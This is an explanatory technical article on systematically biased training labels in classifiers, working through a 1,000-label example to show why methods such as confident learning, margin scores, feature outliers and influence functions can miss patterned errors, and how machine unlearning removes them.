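# Systematically biased training labels: how they are found in a trained model and removed

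## Why patterned label errors do more harm than random ones

Systematically biased labels are wrong labels in a machine-learning dataset that follow a pattern, such as being concentrated in certain inputs, certain classes, or the work of certain labellers. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, learns from examples already labelled by people or automated tools. Correct labels on similar examples usually outweigh scattered mistakes, but when labellers repeatedly make the same mistake on the same kind of input, the classifier learns the mistake as if it were correct. Developers often discover this only after the model is finished, and must then trace the labels responsible and undo their effect. One family of techniques for undoing it is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer affect it, using less computation than training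 the model again.

### How a classifier learns from labels

Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a short message, with a label. The model uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into a probability for each class. A loss function measures how little probability the model gave to the recorded label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often a hundred times or more. The true class affects the calculation only through the recorded label.

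Given plenty of data, a flexible enough model comes close to answering each kind of input with the label that such inputs most often carry. Suppose 100 similar photographs all show dogs, but 94 are labeled "dog" and six are labeled "cat". An ideal learner answers "dog" for all 100, so the six errors don't affect its answers. If 60 are labeled "cat", it answers "cat" for all 100.

Real networks only approximate this rule. They apply what they learn from one kind of input to similar kinds, which can reduce a local error. Santana and Cordeiro (2026) point out in *Forget or Fine-tune?* that networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, which makes them less accurate on new inputs. So random errors also do harm in practice, though usually less than patterned ones.

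### The kinds of label error

Researchers describe label errors by a flip probability, P(recorded label | true label, input), the chance that an input with a certain true label is given a certain recorded label. Types of label error differ in what this probability depends on.

| Kind of error | Flip probability | Systematic? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Same for every input and class; with K classes and error rate ε, each wrong label has probability ε/(K − 1) | No |
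| Class-dependent (asymmetric) | Depends on the true class alone | Yes |
| Instance-dependent | Depends on the true class and the particular input | Yes |
| Group-dependent | Depends on the true class and the group the input belongs to | Yes |
| Open-set | The true class is not on the list, so every available label is wrong | Only if the choice of wrong label follows a pattern |

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) illustrates class-dependent error with annotators who call wolves huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or camera angle. Instance-dependent error comes from the difficulty of the individual case. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced it deliberately by degrading images. In one photograph, lowering the contrast hides a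 dog's fur and snout until it looks like a black cat. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, list real cases of group-dependent error, including medical diagnoses, which are often less accurate for women and for people on low incomes. Group-dependent error is a special case of instance-dependent error when the input reveals the group.

Some of the literature uses older names for these types of error. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) lists them as "noisy completely at random" for symmetric error, "noisy at random" for class-dependent error and "noisy not at random" for the rest. The term "noisy at random" is misleading, since class-dependent error does have a pattern.

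Systematic errors do not average out. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a recorded label as the true value plus three error terms: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Asking the same person again on another day reduces the third term, and asking other people reduces the second if they do not share the tendency. Neither step helps with an item that misleads everybody. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) also shows that some errors persist under repetition. In ten runs of each error process on graph data, instance-dependent errors repeatedly hit the same examples, while class-dependent errors were not concentrated on particular examples within a class.

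An *incorrect* label differs from the truth, whatever the cause. *Biased* describes a collection of labels, since nobody can tell from one wrong label alone whether it belongs to a pattern. A *poisoned* example is one that an attacker has altered to give the model some behaviour, often by planting a trigger, a feature that later sets the behaviour off. Its label may be correct if the attacker changed only the input. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) distinguishes attacks from data errors by intent and studies only the errors. Intent does not change how training processes the examples, but it does affect how much the bad examples resemble one another, which matters a great deal for removing them.

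### The 1,000-label example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 inputs in two groups. Group A has 800 inputs, half of them truly positive, and the annotators labelled all 800 correctly. Group B has 200, also half positive, but the annotators labelled 60 of its 100 positives as negative. Each input's features reveal its group and true class, so they contain enough information for a learner to classify every input correctly.

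| Kind of input | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Ideal learner's answer | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, truly positive (400) | 400 | 0 | Positive | 0 |
| A, truly negative (400) | 0 | 400 | Negative | 0 |
| B, truly positive (100) | 40 | 60 | Negative | 100 |
| B, truly negative (100) | 0 | 100 | Negative | 0 |

Of the 1,000 labels, 60 (6%) are wrong, but the ideal learner misclassifies all 100 positives in group B, 10% of all inputs, because it follows the majority label and most of the labels there are wrong. If the same 60 errors were scattered evenly, about 24 would fall on each of the two kinds of input in group A and about six on each of the two kinds in group B. Correct labels would then outnumber wrong ones by roughly 94 to 6 for every kind of input, and the learner would make no mistakes.

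If 49 of B's 100 positives are mislabeled, the ideal learner still gets all 100 right, but if 51 are mislabeled, it gets all 100 wrong. The overall error rate is a poor guide to this harm because it rises only from 4.9% to 5.1%. Collecting more data with the same proportions doesn't help, since 60% of B's positives would still be mislabeled in a dataset a thousand times larger. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same point about statistical analysis, where systematic errors can bias conclusions even in large samples.

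Scoring models against the recorded labels favors the biased learner over a perfect classifier. The biased learner disagrees with those labels only on the 40 positives in B that the annotators got right, so it scores 96%, although its true accuracy is 90%. A perfect classifier would disagree with all 60 wrong labels and score 94%.

The labels in group B still carry information, because forty per cent of its true positives are labelled positive and none of its true negatives are. Someone who knew how the errors arose could use that difference to recover the true labels, but ordinary training discards it.

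### How far theory and experiment bear this out

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out the general case. Let m*(x) be the true probability of a class for input x, and m(x) the probability of seeing that class as the recorded label. Under symmetric error at rate ε with c classes,

m(x) = m*(x) · (1 − cε/(c − 1)) + ε/(c − 1).

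Uniform random error multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the most probable class stays the same as long as the factor is positive. This holds while the error rate ε is below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. For class-dependent error, the limit is s/(s + 1), where s is the number of wrong classes that the errors spread over. If every error in a class goes to one particular wrong class, the limit is 50% however many classes there are. When the error rate varies from input to input, no overall rate guarantees that the most probable class stays the same, because the limit applies to the rate in each region. In the 1,000-label example, the rate is 60% among B's positives, above the two-class limit, although the overall rate is 6%.

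Their experiments support the theory, though not in every case. On synthetic data, a small neural network lost significant accuracy at error rates of only 10% and 20% when the errors fell on inputs far from any true class boundary, where the correct answer ought to be clearest. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the team tested four training methods designed to handle label errors. At a 20% error rate, accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between errors that depended on the class and errors that depended on the individual image. At 40%, with errors spread over two wrong classes, the four methods were about two to eight points less accurate with image-dependent errors than with class-dependent ones. When all errors went to a single wrong class, though, one method did much worse with class-dependent errors.

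*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error more directly, with more reassuring results. The study trained a model to outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images, after corrupting a share of the training outlines either at random, with every structure equally likely to be affected, or systematically, with the same structure mislabelled each time. Random errors had surprisingly little effect. Systematic errors did more damage, but the model still performed well when they affected as many as half of the images. The majority rule would put the breaking point at roughly half, because below that most images still teach the correct outline. In practice, according to the paper, annotation errors usually affect under 10% of data. This is reassuring only for errors spread across the whole dataset, since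 the error rate in the 1,000-label example is also under 10%.

### Where the patterns come from

Ambiguous instructions are one source of patterned errors. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 specialists who work on or study perception systems for automated driving. One recalled that annotators had to mark "relevant" pedestrians under guidelines that didn't define the word. Another said annotators had systematically mislabelled subsets of the data, such as red cars, perhaps because supervisors had read the instructions differently. Experts who later reviewed the findings put systematic mislabelling among the most damaging errors.

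Automated labelling inherently produces patterned errors. Developers sometimes save labour by writing labelling rules, such as one quoted by Chibane and colleagues that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". That rule will mislabel every review that calls a film "far from pleasant". Language models used as labellers may have a similar weakness. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that they agreed with one another more than with human annotators, so a vote among several models may confirm an error they share.

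The best-documented case involves people who misread a dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that in collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, those in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive. A classifier they trained on one collection of about 25,000 tweets reached 91.4% accuracy on held-out tweets from the same collection. Yet among tweets that the annotators had labelled inoffensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The model had extended the bias to tweets the annotators considered inoffensive, much as the ideal learner turns 60 wrong labels into 100 wrong answers.

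A difference in labels between dialects does not by itself prove that the labels are wrong, so the researchers had to assume that neither dialect is inherently more toxic. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. When they told new annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the average rating of how offensive it might be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text was the same, so part of the original rating came from the annotators. Prejudice probably contributes too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites later work in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. People who rate the answers of AI systems also bring shared leanings to the training data.

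### Why the fault surfaces late, and what can follow

An accuracy of 91.4% gives nobody a reason to look for label errors, and test labels from the same annotators repeat the same mistakes. One of the specialists whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that, with so much data, manual review "is not economically viable" and errors remain undetected. Santana and Cordeiro mention that researchers cleaned even the widely used public datasets COCO (everyday photographs) and DDSM (mammograms) only after publication, and that models retrained on the cleaned versions performed better.

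By then a trained model exists, and its owner has to decide what to do with it. The *forget set* is the group of training examples that someone has identified as bad. The *retain set* is everything else. *Retraining* means discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the retain set alone, which is reliable but can take hundreds of passes over the data. Machine unlearning starts from the existing model instead and uses the forget set and the retain set to adjust it, often in a few passes, aiming for a model that behaves like the retrained one. In symbols:

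- original model = Train(all data)
- retrained model = Train(retain set)
- unlearned model = Unlearn(original model, forget set, retain set) ≈ retrained model

Researchers first developed unlearning to delete private data. With biased labels, the purpose is to recover lost accuracy. Researchers call this version of the problem corrective unlearning, and in it the model's owner has often identified only some of the bad data.

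The retain set may still contain bad labels that nobody has found. Suppose an auditor of the 1,000-label example finds 15 of the 60 wrong labels, a discovery rate of 25%. Those 15 examples form the forget set, and the other 985 form the retain set. Among group B's positives, the retain set has 40 correct labels and 45 wrong ones. Most of these labels are still wrong, so even a model retrained from scratch on the retain set would misclassify every positive in the group.

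## Finding wrong labels from a model's own predictions

Auditors can rarely check every label by hand. Many automated methods train a classifier on the recorded labels and look for examples where its predictions differ from those labels. (Influence functions instead start from a model's mistakes and estimate which training labels caused them.) Looking for disagreement works well when wrong labels are exceptions to what the classifier has learned, but the classifier may learn a systematic bias and predict the same wrong labels.

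### Confident learning

Confident learning is one of the most widely used of these methods. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out its general form in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as a software package, cleanlab. It needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with almost any classifier. The method has four steps.

1. Obtain out-of-sample probabilities. The auditor splits the data into parts (four in the paper's experiments), trains a model on all parts but one, and uses it to predict the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the auditor has probabilities for every example from a model that never saw its label. A model that had seen the label might have memorised it.

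2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the mean predicted probability of j among the n_j examples labelled j:

   t_j = (1/n_j) · Σ p(j | x), summed over the examples labelled j.

   Models are often more confident about some classes than others, and the threshold rises or falls to match.

3. Count the likely true labels. An example probably belongs to class j if its predicted probability for j reaches t_j. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. If it reaches none, the count leaves it out. The results go into a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each likely true label.

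4. Flag the examples whose recorded label and likely true label differ.

Rescaling the table to match the number of recorded labels in each class also gives an estimate of how many examples of each class are mislabeled as each other class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an estimated 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile". Confident learning can therefore find some systematic errors, such as this one.

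Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. The chance of a label error must depend only on the true class, and each class's label must be more common among its own members than among members of any other class.

The scattered version of the 1,000-label example meets these conditions. About 30 of the 500 true positives are labelled negative, and about 30 of the 500 true negatives are labelled positive. An ideal model gives every input a probability of 0.94 for its true class and 0.06 for the other, so each threshold is (470 × 0.94 + 30 × 0.06)/500 = 0.887. Every wrongly labelled input has a probability of 0.94 for its true class, which is above the threshold, so confident learning flags all 60 wrong labels and no correct ones.

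### The same method on biased labels

In the biased version, all 60 errors fall on group B's positives. An ideal model reproduces the proportions of the recorded labels:

| Kind of input | Recorded labels | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, truly positive (400) | 400 positive | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A, truly negative (400) | 400 negative | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B, truly positive (100) | 40 positive, 60 negative | 0.4 | 0.6 |
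| B, truly negative (100) | 100 negative | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The thresholds are:

- negative: (500 × 1.0 + 60 × 0.6)/560 = 536/560 = 0.957
- positive: (400 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.4)/440 = 416/440 = 0.945

Group B's positives, at 0.6 and 0.4, reach neither threshold, so the count leaves out all 100 of them. The table contains only 400 positives labelled positive and 500 negatives labelled negative. Confident learning therefore flags none of the 60 wrong labels and estimates that the dataset has no errors. Leaving out inputs that reach no threshold is useful because it keeps pictures of things outside the list of classes from distorting the count, but here it excludes all the inputs with wrong labels.

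A simpler rule flags every example whose label differs from the model's top prediction. The top prediction for group B's positives is "negative", so this rule flags the 40 positive labels, all of which are correct, and none of the 60 wrong ones. This is worse than flagging nothing, because an auditor who changed those 40 labels to match the model would leave group B with no positive labels and erase the only evidence in the data that anything was wrong.

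A model that has learned a bias from its training labels reproduces it in its predictions. In this example, the model gives the wrong labels a probability of 0.6 and the correct ones 0.4, so any method that treats agreement between prediction and label as a sign of correctness will rate the wrong labels as more reliable.

Confident learning's thresholds can fail even when the model has not learned the bias. If the annotators had mislabelled only 30 of group B's 100 positives, the model would give all 100 a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and classify them correctly. The simpler rule would then flag only the 30 wrong labels. Confident learning would flag none, because its positive threshold, the average predicted probability of "positive" over everything labelled positive, would be 449/470, or 0.955. In this example, group A's 400 certain predictions keep the threshold above the model's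 prediction for group B at any error rate, so the method would always miss group B's errors.

An auditor can still use the probabilities to decide where to look, since the model's predictions are uncertain only for group B's positives. Checking the 60 labels with the lowest predicted probability would turn up the 40 correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Checking 100 would uncover all 60 wrong labels. This works less well on real data, because predictions are also uncertain for correctly labelled inputs that are rare or difficult. In a toy example from Chibane and colleagues, one class makes up 10% of the data and each of the two classes contains five wrong labels. Their unadjusted detector gave its lowest trust scores to examples from the small class, whether or not their labels were correct.

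Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities until they match how often each class is correct on a separate set of examples. With biased data, the result depends on which labels that set uses. If the auditor calibrated the model in the 1,000-label example against more of the recorded labels, the predicted probability of 0.4 would stay the same, because 40% of group B's positives are labeled positive. If the auditor instead used a *trusted set*, a small set of examples whose labels somebody has checked carefully, the inputs with a predicted probability of 0.4 would all turn out to be positive. Calibration would then raise the 0.4 to 1.0, and confident learning would flag all 60 wrong labels.

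### How predictions change during training

Confident learning uses one set of predictions per example. Other methods record predictions after every epoch (one pass over the training data), because networks tend to learn widely shared patterns before they memorise individual exceptions. A label that contradicts a shared pattern may therefore disagree with the network's predictions for much of training, even if the network eventually fits it.

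Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, combine two such signals. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. It is H = −Σ p_k log p_k over the classes k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. In their medical images, entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled examples and stayed high for mislabelled ones. It also stayed high for difficult examples with correct labels, so the researchers added the second signal, whether the top prediction matches the recorded label. Their score for an example is

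score = Σ over epochs of (+H if the top prediction matches the label, −H if it does not).

Difficult but correctly labelled examples often start with negative terms and gain positive ones later, while mislabelled examples mostly accumulate negative terms. The researchers move some randomly chosen examples into an invented extra class, where their labels are certain to be wrong, and use their average score as the cut-off.

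They tested the method on random errors and on patterned errors, which followed the mistakes of a reference classifier so that commonly confused classes swapped labels more often. They report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and raises few false alarms. On skin-lesion photographs with 10% patterned errors, their method scored 47.8, against 38.1 for confident learning. Dropping the agreement signal cut the score to 35.3, and using only the final epoch cut it to 35.7. The full method also outperformed the others on real errors, scoring 83.6 on chest X-rays labelled from written reports, against 80.3 for the next best method.

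All this assumes that the model's predictions keep contradicting the wrong labels. In the 1,000-label example, once the model has settled at 0.6 and 0.4, each further epoch adds 0.67 to the scores of the 60 wrong labels and subtracts 0.67 from the scores of the 40 correct ones. The method would do better if the network first applied what it had learned from group A's positives to group B, because its early predictions would then contradict the wrong labels. That is plausible when the two groups look alike, but these experiments don't show whether it happens, because their patterned errors depended only on the class.

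### Outliers in the feature space

A network's final layer turns a list of internal numbers, called features, into class probabilities. Two inputs can have similar features even if their recorded labels differ. A mislabelled example may therefore have features close to those of its true class and far from those of other examples that share its recorded label.

Adaptive Label Error Detection (ALED) searches for such outliers. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, argue that the last layers of a network are the most likely to fit wrong labels, so features from just before the final layer should preserve more of the truth than the predictions do. ALED compresses those features to a few dimensions. One dimension runs along the line between the averages of the two classes, and the others point in random directions. It then fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped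 distribution) to the examples carrying each label, using an estimation method that resists distortion by outliers. Finally it compares how well each example fits the two distributions:

Λ = likelihood under the other label / likelihood under the recorded label.

ALED repeats the fitting with ten sets of random directions, averages the likelihoods, and by default flags an example if Λ is above 2.

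When 5% of the labels in a set of chest X-rays were flipped at random, ALED found 84.7% of the wrong labels and confident learning found 42.3%. About 84% of the labels ALED flagged were actually wrong, compared with 94% for confident learning. In another test, with 10% of the labels flipped, removing the flagged examples and retraining the model reduced its errors on clean test data by 33.8% with ALED and 6.2% with confident learning. On a small set of 546 breast images, ALED found only 7.4% of the wrong labels, and confident learning found none. ALED's advantage was also smaller for networks that had not been pretrained on a large general image collection, probably because their features were further from the Gaussian distribution ALED assumes. ALED handles only two classes at a time.

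ALED also needs most examples with a given label to be labelled correctly, but only across the whole class, which is easier to satisfy than a majority within every group. In the 1,000-label example, the 60 wrong labels are only 11% of everything labelled negative. If group B's positives have features like those of group A's positives, ALED could flag all 60, where methods based on the model's final predictions fail. However, the network learned its features from the same biased labels, so it may have moved group B's positives towards the negatives. ALED would then flag the 40 correct labels. Chaudhry and colleagues flipped labels only at random, so their results don't show which of these happens. A network trained mostly on other data seems safer, because the biased labels have had less effect on its features.

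### Comparing the methods

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detection methods under common rules, whereas a new method is usually compared with others on datasets its inventors chose. The paper splits existing methods into three parts and tests the combinations. The parts are whether the model was trained on the label being checked, how the method measures disagreement between prediction and label, and how it combines measurements from different epochs. Each method flags as many examples as there are wrong labels in the dataset, and its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. With a 20% error rate, picking at random would miss 80%.

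The 17 settings covered photographs and tables of data, with artificial and real errors. The most reliable method averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs and measured the margin, which is how far the average for the strongest competing class exceeded the average for the recorded label. It ranked near the top in every setting, though not always first. The table compares it with two common alternatives on the photograph datasets, leaving out two settings with 50% random errors. In the "paired" settings, all mislabeled examples of a class are given the same wrong label.

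| Dataset and type of error | Error rate | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by last-epoch loss | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 6.1% | 13.3% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 20% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 17.7% | 49.3% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, human, combined labels | 9% | 23.4% | 33.9% | 52.5% |
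| CIFAR-10N, human, worst labels | 40% | 12.6% | 15.8% | 27.8% |
| Clothing1M, real | 38% | 28.4% | 32.3% | 41.6% |
| Food-101N, real | 19% | 35.1% | 43.8% | 66.3% |

The rules put confident learning at a disadvantage because the number of examples it flags is set by the method itself. Pickler and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which the averaged margin flagged only as many examples as confident learning had. On CIFAR-100 with paired errors, confident learning missed 40.2% and the averaged margin missed 11.7%. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real errors, the gap was only about two percentage points.

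The choice of measure matters a great deal for patterned errors. The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded label, whereas the margin compares that label with the highest-scoring other label, so it responds to confusion between two particular classes. With paired errors on CIFAR-100, switching from loss to margin at the last epoch cut the share of errors missed from 49% to 30%, and averaging the margin over epochs cut it to 18%. Out-of-sample predictions, the first step of confident learning, often did not help. For paired errors on CIFAR-10, the last-epoch margin missed 29% of errors with them and 12% without. The researchers suggest this is because each model in the out-of-sample procedure has less data to learn from, and because different models' confidence levels may not be comparable.

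Even the paired errors are mild compared with those in the 1,000-label example, because 80% of the labels in every class remain correct. The benchmark has no artificial errors that depend on the input, and the researchers list these as still to be tested. Indirect evidence suggests they are harder. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two training methods that treat high loss as a sign of a wrong label, failed in some of the tests that Islam and colleagues built by degrading images, but did not fail in the same way when unreliable labellers made similar numbers of errors.

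### A document collection checked by hand

To test a detector on naturally biased labels, someone must first establish the correct ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports such a check of RVL-CDIP, a standard test collection for document classification. The collection contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote some, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. The project lead reviewed each page a student marked as wrong or unsure.

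The review found a wrong or unsure label on 4,719 of the 40,000 test pages (11.8%). These labels also distort any accuracy score computed from the test pages. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the same pages with eleven models, all trained on the original labels of the separate training pages. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. With its default settings, it found 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the review had marked, and 40% to 57% of its flags were right.

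Of the eleven models, the one that scored highest against the original test labels found the fewest wrong labels. This fits the researchers' explanation that the same errors recur in the same direction in the training and test pages because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. For example, 3,253 pages labelled as letters turned out to be memos, while only 92 labelled as memos turned out to be letters. A model that learns the training labels well therefore learns these errors too.

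Some of the shortfall has other causes. The 11.8% includes unsure labels and pages that fit two categories, where the recorded label is arguably acceptable. The researchers also say the line between letters and memos is often unclear, so another team might have drawn it elsewhere. The many pages that belong to none of the 16 categories don't seem to add to the shortfall, because confident learning found their wrong labels about as often as it found labels with a clear correction.

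On RVL-CDIP, flagging every label that differs from the model's top prediction did better than the default method, finding 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels. In the 1,000-label example, the same rule flags only correct labels, because most labels on the affected inputs are wrong. In RVL-CDIP, many of the errors are probably a minority among similar pages, so the model's top prediction can be right even where its confidence is below the threshold. Checking the 4,719 pages with the lowest label-quality scores would have found 34.5% to 40.0% of the wrong labels.

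Results varied widely between categories. These figures are averages over the eleven models:

| Category | Wrong or unsure labels | Pages flagged | Share of wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40.2% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 36.0% |

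Confident learning flagged a smaller share of letters than of presentations, although letters had about five times as many wrong labels. An auditor who used the flags to assign human reviewers would have sent too few to letters, the worst category. This pattern is not consistent across categories, since emails had fewer wrong labels than forms and the method found far fewer of them.

A small cluster of placeholder pages in the collection behaves almost exactly like group B. These pages read "image not available" and belong to no category, but most are labelled "advertisement". The test set has 54 of them, 43 labelled "advertisement" and 11 labelled as something else. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54. Comparing the labels with any of these classifiers' top predictions would therefore flag the 11 and miss the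 other 43.

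## Tracing a model's errors back to particular labels

An auditor can start with a known error instead of comparing labels with predictions. They take an input that the model gets wrong and whose correct label is certain, then look for the training labels that pushed the model towards that error. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, can estimate which labels did this without retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

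### The question and the formula

Suppose one training example, z, counted for slightly more during training. The model's weights would shift a little, and so would its loss on a checked example, z′. Influence is the rate of that change:

influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- L(z) is the finished model's loss on example z.
- ∇L(z), the gradient, is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases.
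- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one example into a shift in the weights.
- The raised ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

A positive influence score means that extra weight on z raises the loss on z′, so z is called harmful, and a negative score means z is helpful. Some papers reverse the signs. Removing z from a dataset of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the loss on z′ changes by about −influence/n.

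A correct label can still harm a model's predictions. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. After the researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not returned, the model misjudged many children in the test data. For its prediction about one of those children, the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient. The three who had returned contributed to the error even though their records were accurate, so a person still has to check the examples the method flags.

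### One trusted example on the biased data

In the 1,000-label example, 60 of group B's 100 positives are labeled negative. Suppose a single weight controls the model's answer for those 100 inputs, and a logistic function turns that weight into p, the predicted probability of "positive". Training brings p to 0.4, the share of the 100 inputs labeled positive.

For a logistic model the gradient is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a positive label and y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The Hessian is the average of p(1 − p) over the dataset, with inputs that don't depend on this weight counted as zero. Only 100 of the 1,000 inputs depend on it, so the Hessian is 100 × 0.24/1,000 = 0.024. The auditor checks one more positive example from group B and labels it correctly, which gives a trusted gradient of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

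| Training label | Gradient | Product with trusted gradient | Influence | Estimated change in trusted loss if removed | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, wrong (60) | 0.4 | −0.24 | +10 | −0.0100 | −0.0101 |
| Positive, right (40) | −0.6 | +0.36 | −15 | +0.0150 | +0.0153 |

All 60 wrong labels have a harmful influence and all 40 right ones have a helpful influence, so one trusted example separates them completely. Confident learning flagged none of the 60. Influence also separates the labels at the lower error rate where confident learning failed, with 30 wrong labels and p = 0.7. The products there are −0.21 for wrong labels and +0.09 for right ones.

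The estimates are less accurate for large groups because the formula assumes a small change to the model. The summed scores predict that removing all 60 wrong labels would lower the trusted loss by 0.60, but retraining without them would lower it by 0.92, to zero. The ranking is still correct. Real networks respond less uniformly to the 100 inputs than a single weight does, so an auditor would want more than one trusted example.

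### The trusted set decides which biases are visible

If the person who checks the extra example shares the annotators' bias and labels it negative, the trusted gradient becomes +0.4. The products are then +0.16 for the wrong labels and −0.24 for the right ones, so the 60 wrong labels look helpful and the 40 right ones look harmful.

Using more of the original annotators' labels as the trusted set is no better, because a model that has fitted their bias makes no systematic error when measured against labels with the same bias. About 40% of group B's positives in that set would be labelled positive, so their average gradient would be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and every influence score would be zero.

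A trusted set with no positives from group B also produces only zeros. Those inputs make up a tenth of the data, so an auditor who checks 20 inputs at random has about a 12% chance of missing them all. Rarer groups are even easier to miss. It makes sense to sample each suspected group deliberately, but an auditor can only do this for groups they already suspect.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about people's preferences between chatbot answers. A trusted set that favours concise answers exposes labellers who prefer long ones. Expertise or extra care may not be enough if the checkers share the first annotators' misunderstanding. For example, careful checkers who also misread African American English would approve the same wrong labels.

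### Self-influence needs no trusted labels

Checking labels costs money, and an auditor may have no trusted set. Koh and Liang proposed measuring each example's influence on its own loss instead. This *self-influence* is large when the model would fit the example much worse if trained without it. In a test on 4,147 emails, they flipped 10% of the spam labels at random and simulated a reviewer who checked the highest-ranked emails first. The reviewer found the flipped labels sooner when ranking by self-influence than when ranking by training loss or checking at random.

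*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) repeated the task on the same emails with a small, correctly labelled validation set, and reported better results from tracing the model's mistakes on that set than from self-influence.

Self-influence works on random errors because nothing else in the data supports them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that correctly labelled examples usually score low because the model learns the same answer from similar examples. Systematically biased labels support one another too, so they can also score low. In the 1,000-label example, self-influence is proportional to 0.4² = 0.16 for a wrong label and 0.6² = 0.36 for a right one, so all 40 right labels rank as more suspicious than any of the 60 wrong ones. If the same 60 errors were scattered evenly across all 1,000 labels, a wrong label would score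 about 245 times as high as a right one on the same kind of input.

### Approximations for large networks

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert. Koh and Liang's method avoids building the Hessian. It first solves for H⁻¹∇L(z′) by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. It then multiplies the result by each training example's gradient. The slow first step runs once per trusted example, or once in total if the auditor averages the loss over the trusted set.

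Other methods simplify the formula further:

| Method | What it does with the Hessian |
|---|---|
| LiSSA | Estimates the product with H⁻¹ from random samples of the training data |
| K-FAC | Approximates H for each layer as a combination of two much smaller matrices |
| Diagonal approximation | Keeps one number per weight and ignores interactions between weights |
| DataInf | Replaces H⁻¹ with a formula that needs only products of gradients |
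| Gradient similarity | Drops H and multiplies the two gradients directly |
| TracIn | Drops H and adds up gradient products from several points in training, weighted by the learning rate |

Storage is also a problem, because each gradient contains one number for every weight being trained. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving the products.

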